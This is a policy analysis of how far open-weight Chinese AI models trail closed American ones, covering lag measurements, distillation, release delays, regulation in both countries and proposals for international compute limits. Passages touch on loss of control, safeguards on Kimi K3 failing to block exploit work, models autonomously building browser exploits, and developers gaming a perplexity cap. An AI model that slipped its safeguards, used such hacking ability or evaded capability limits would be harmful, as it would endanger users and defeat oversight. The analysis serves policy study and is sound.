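The best Chinese models that outsiders can examine are open-weight, so most estimates of the gap compare them with the best closed American models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

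A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. When Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on November 4, the lag was 64 days. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could use the model through Moonshot's service on October 23, and counting to that date gives 52 days. The same model on the same index can therefore be less than two months behind or more than three, depending on the date someone chooses.

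Other general measures give a somewhat longer lag. The research group Epoch AI reported an average of four months for the period from January 2026, using its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In that time, the tasks that the best closed models could handle had become about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

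The gap in hacking ability, which matters more for national security, appears to be wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability in October 2026 as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. UK AISI's own tests in July put the lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on short hacking tasks, but only as well as one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

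| Who measured it | Ability | When | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after both hacking estimates and does little to change them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, and that neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters.

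All these estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If so, official testers with secret tasks can measure the gap better than anyone who relies on published scores.

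### What the public lag leaves out

Raschka counts only models the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff had wide access to Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. If 42 days were typical for American developers, the 93-day lag would be 135 days when measured from internal use.

That correction may be too large, because Chinese companies hold models back too. Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first such case they knew of in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Nobody outside these companies can say how their best unreleased models compare.

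An American company knows what it has in its own laboratory but can only estimate what Moonshot has. It may also want officials to think China is close behind so that they drop a new rule, or investors to think its lead is large so that they fund it. A government that requires reports on internal models, tests foreign models itself and has intelligence services can make a better estimate than any single company. Its testing of Chinese models does not slow American developers, because it takes none of their time.

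### Chips and distillation

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States uses export controls to preserve this advantage, and in November 2026 it announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. If the American lead in AI depended only on computing power, one might expect a seven-to-one advantage to produce a lead of more than a few months.

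Chinese developers have made up some of the difference through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

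A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much it has narrowed the gap. Measuring that would require comparing similar models trained with and without the outputs of American models.

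Distillation can't copy everything a leading model does, and it doesn't remove the need for chips. It may help less with hacking than with general skills, which would fit the wider gap in hacking. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason why Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, did much worse than the leading American models at writing exploits.

Ideas flow in both directions between the US and China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. A slowdown in either country would therefore affect the other, although nobody has measured by how much.

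This dependence weakens the argument that delaying a release hands China the lead. Chinese developers can't collect answers from a model they can't use, so if American outputs are as important as the US official believes, holding back a model for a month also delays some of the Chinese work that would have drawn on it. Those who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason to fear a short delay before release. A pause in American development should worry them more, because Chinese companies would still be learning from models already on sale.

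### What a 30-day preview would use up

Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days for government testing, about a third of Raschka's 93-day lag, but delaying a model's release has very different effects from delaying its development.

Suppose an American developer delays every release by 30 days but keeps working on the next model. If Chinese developers kept to their old schedule, the public lag would fall from 93 days to 63 and stay there. The gap between what the laboratories had built would not change.

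If the developer had to stop all work for 30 days after every 90 days spent building a model, it would lose about 91 days of work a year. If Chinese developers continued at their old pace, almost the whole 93-day lead would disappear within a year.

The executive order's preview delays only a model's release, because the company can keep training its next one. A suspension under the FRONTIER Act could also cover development, so an emergency order that lasted months could significantly reduce the lead over China. But such an order would cover one model rather than the whole industry.

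A developer that delays a release still loses sales and user feedback, and its customers may go elsewhere. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on June 13, the day after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. He thought the company wanted to take advantage of the moment. This is an example of a rival using an American restriction in its marketing, but it is not evidence that many customers switched for good.

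The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits by working backwards from Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. If defenders get a closed model with similar skills several months earlier, they can use that time to find flaws and speed up repairs. Officials can therefore use the lag between closed and open models to estimate how long they have to prepare.

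The preview does not help with Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House framework so far does not cover open models. Officials have to wait until such a model is public and then test it quickly, so they need staff and computing power ready in advance.

### What the rules cost in money

There is little published evidence of what SB 53 or the EU's code of practice has cost companies. Advance estimates suggest that the sums are small for a frontier developer. For example, the smallest company that the FRONTIER Act would cover spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and a $5 million yearly audit would take about 0.15% of that.

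A rule could slow a company more than its monetary cost suggests if it took up much of the time of the few engineers who can explain a model to an auditor, because they are also building the next one. Regulatory uncertainty can be expensive too. The improvised restrictions of June kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, which probably cost Anthropic far more than filing a report would have.

These figures don't support the claim that every rule would give China the lead, but they leave open whether heavier rules would, such as requiring a ten-month review before licensing each model. At the present pace, a review that long would last longer than the lead on most of the measures above.

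### What China requires of its own companies

Chinese developers also face rules, some stricter than the American ones. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence opinion. No general federal law imposes a similar condition on American companies.

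The tests concentrate on what a model says. A technical standard from February 2024 required companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set they should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from making a model refuse every sensitive question.

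A company can pass tests like these with a model that is very good at hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block work on exploits or attacks, according to The Decoder. A Chinese policy framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance rather than law. The 2023 measures also leave out models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they have much the same gap on internal deployment as the American state laws.

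Chinese AI companies must meet a filing requirement that many American executives would oppose, which counts against the idea that only the West slows itself down. They have narrowed the gap while meeting this requirement, but they might have advanced faster without it.

### Control, secrecy and public opinion

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that winning the race gains nothing if the winner loses control of what it builds. In the race model, a victory with a safety level of 0.1 ends in disaster nine times out of ten, whoever wins. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely will worry more about a Chinese victory. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how dangerous the technology is. Better tests could narrow that disagreement, but measuring the gap with China could not.

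Others worry that giving models to government testers would expose American secrets. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so a thief could carry a frontier model out of a building on a portable drive. Testing through an interface avoids most of this risk, because the parameters stay on the company's computers. Testers could still collect the model's answers, and the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 such answers to make useful training data. But ordinary customers can collect as many once the model is on sale.

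The fear is more justified when officials want to train a model further, which is often the best way to bring out a hidden ability. The company could reduce the risk by running that training on its own machines with examples the government supplies. A government that asks for deep access also needs security at least as good as the company's, or it becomes the easier target.

Most Americans appear willing to accept some delay. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Respondents were not asked to accept a Chinese lead, so the result is better evidence of support for rules in general than of what voters would choose if they believed the race was close.

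### Limits that would cover both countries

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind. Barnett concludes that lasting restraint has to be international, with each side able to check the other's compliance. He describes an agreement in which states would ban training above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and limit research that would make the ban ineffective.

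His plan concentrates on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, no one knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Waiting also makes a limit harder to enforce. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then need about 10²⁵ in two years at the slowest rate, and fewer than 3 × 10²² at the fastest. The range is so wide that officials could not safely leave a threshold unchanged.

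Barnett wants governments to keep track of chips, develop ways to monitor them and follow capabilities at home and abroad, so that they could impose restraint later if they chose. He does not ask for an immediate halt. He points to the nuclear treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can't count copies of a file as they can missiles.

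He also recommends that the United States and China exchange information about data centres and the abilities of their internal AI models. But the race models imply that each country might cut safety further if the exchange revealed that the two were nearly level and a small advantage would decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is also dangerous, because it can prevent the trust needed for an agreement. The exchange is therefore safest as part of a deal that already limits what each side may do with the information.

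American companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may surpass people, and go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten each time has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in five lowers it to 5.

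Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with his company's figures and an offer to work together, but he doubted perplexity as a measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. Models could then get better at hacking while staying within the limit.

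The exchange shows that two leading competitors will consider a common limit, which is surprising if the argument from competition is right. But they have not yet agreed how to measure what they would be limiting, and the plan would do little about the race with China unless Chinese developers joined. American officials could test a Chinese company's open-weight models against such a limit, but they would need Beijing's consent to check models the company kept private.
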